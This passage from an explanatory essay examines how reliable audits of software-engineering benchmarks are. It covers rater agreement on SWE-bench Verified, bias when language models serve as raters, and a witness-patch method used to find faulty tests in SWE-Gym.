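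The filter also took models' past performance as an input. Like the selection for OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified, it therefore probably missed lenient tests more often than strict ones. If so, dropping only the tasks it flagged would tend to raise scores.

OpenAI doesn't report kappa for the two reviews, but its totals imply a maximum of 0.51. Kappa reaches that value if the engineers' 249 tasks include all 200 from the agent-assisted review, in which case the two reviews agree on 237 of 286 tasks (83%). Counting the 445 unreviewed tasks as agreements would raise the maximum to 0.84, which is a good reason to calculate kappa only on tasks that both reviews examined. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the five engineers agreed with one another or how it combined their labels.

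The five engineers first formed a judgment from the task, its tests and the reference patch, and could then consult the pipeline's analysis before choosing a label. Their labels are therefore not fully independent of the pipeline or of each other, since one mistaken analysis could have misled all five. They judged 49 more tasks broken than the pipeline did, so they did not simply copy its analysis. Every task they saw was already suspected of being broken. With no sound tasks mixed in, the audit cannot measure how often they would call a sound task broken.

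The two reviews agreed less about what was wrong. The engineers' judgments matched 74% of the categories that the agent-assisted review assigned. That figure excludes faults that only the engineers noticed, and it is higher because they could choose several categories for one task. For 9.4% of the 731 tasks, the label the engineers chose most often was lenient tests, but the agent-assisted review found that fault in only 4.1%. The audit is therefore good evidence that at least a quarter of the tasks had serious faults, but much weaker evidence of how common each fault was.

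### Language models as raters

Models can label thousands of bugs more cheaply than any team of engineers, and on some tasks they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models that are now old. On whether a variable's name suited its value, agreement averaged 0.49 between a model and a person and 0.52 between two people. On other tasks, the models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people who sorted software research papers into 22 topics had a kappa of 0.62, and a model's kappa with each of them was between 0.64 and 0.80.

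A model can agree well with human raters and still be biased. The raters at Google judged 44 of the 115 patches valid (38%). Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from requirements that engineers had corrected, accepted 41 of those but also 22 of the 71 invalid ones, so its labels would have given a success rate of 55%. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) reports a bias in the other direction, with a model consistently scoring the context in prompts lower than people did.

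Testing a model mostly on clear cases can also make it look more reliable than it is. Gemini's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.75 on the 81 patches where the raters had been unanimous, but 0.57 on all 115. Aggarwal and Hu's pair of models flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier audits had found too strict and only 4% of those known to be fine. The two models had a kappa of 0.82 on these tasks, which were mostly clear cases, but 0.61 on all of SWE-bench Verified.

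Agreement between models is also easy to raise without making them more accurate. When Aggarwal and Hu showed both models the reference patch, kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.87 on 138 tasks, but accuracy did not measurably change. Seeing the same solution may have led both models to the same opinion. An evaluator who wants to replace human raters with models still needs human labels for comparison, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that one formal test of whether such a replacement is justified requires at least three human annotators.

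### Making the models prove it

A model that only reads code can miss faults that running the code would reveal. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) reports that two model judges matched the results of running security patches in only 76% to 81% of cases, and missed errors as basic as broken syntax. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore counted a suspected error only if somebody could reproduce it by running code. They used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to audit SWE-Gym, a collection of Python tasks for training repair agents.

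Both models rated every check in the fail-to-pass tests. If either flagged a check that might reject a correct fix, agents running on each model wrote a "witness", a patch that followed the bug report but differed from the reference patch in the suspect detail. The task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a witness that the model behind it judged reasonable. When the ratings conflicted or were uncertain, the models reviewed each other's witnesses and debated. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected correct fixes by this standard. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and the other 128 remained contested.

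Running the code proves that the tests reject the witness, but whether the witness is a correct fix is still a model's opinion. Two of the researchers therefore labelled a sample without seeing the audit's verdicts. Both judged that 33 of 45 suspect checks demanded something that neither the report nor the repository settled. Of 30 checks that the audit had cleared, one researcher objected to three and the other to one. The verdicts are clearly informative, but perhaps a quarter of the suspect checks were fair.

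The models agreed much less about whether patches were correct. Of 1,854 patches that passed the tests, Claude labeled 705 wrong and GPT labeled 1,088 wrong, with a kappa of 0.50. Both labeled 656 wrong, and a script reproduced the fault in 484 of those. The share of wrong patches is 26% counting only those with a reproduced fault, 35% counting all that both models labeled wrong, and 59% counting all that GPT labeled wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the 26% figure and call it conservative, since some wrong patches are hard to expose with a script.

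Their main finding depends less on the labels. In a sample of 512 tasks, faulty tests were far more common among the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts than among those it sometimes solved. The raters had not seen the small model's results, so those could not have influenced the labels. The researchers also repeated the comparison with other labels:

| Which tasks count as faulty | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
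| --- | --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 74% | 20% |
| Only verdicts that both models upheld | 68% | 13% |
| Also tasks that the audit repaired | 83% | 28% |
| Tasks marked by Wang, Xu and He's annotators, in a larger sample | 61% | 21% |

The exact percentages change with the labels, but the gap is at least 40 points in every row.
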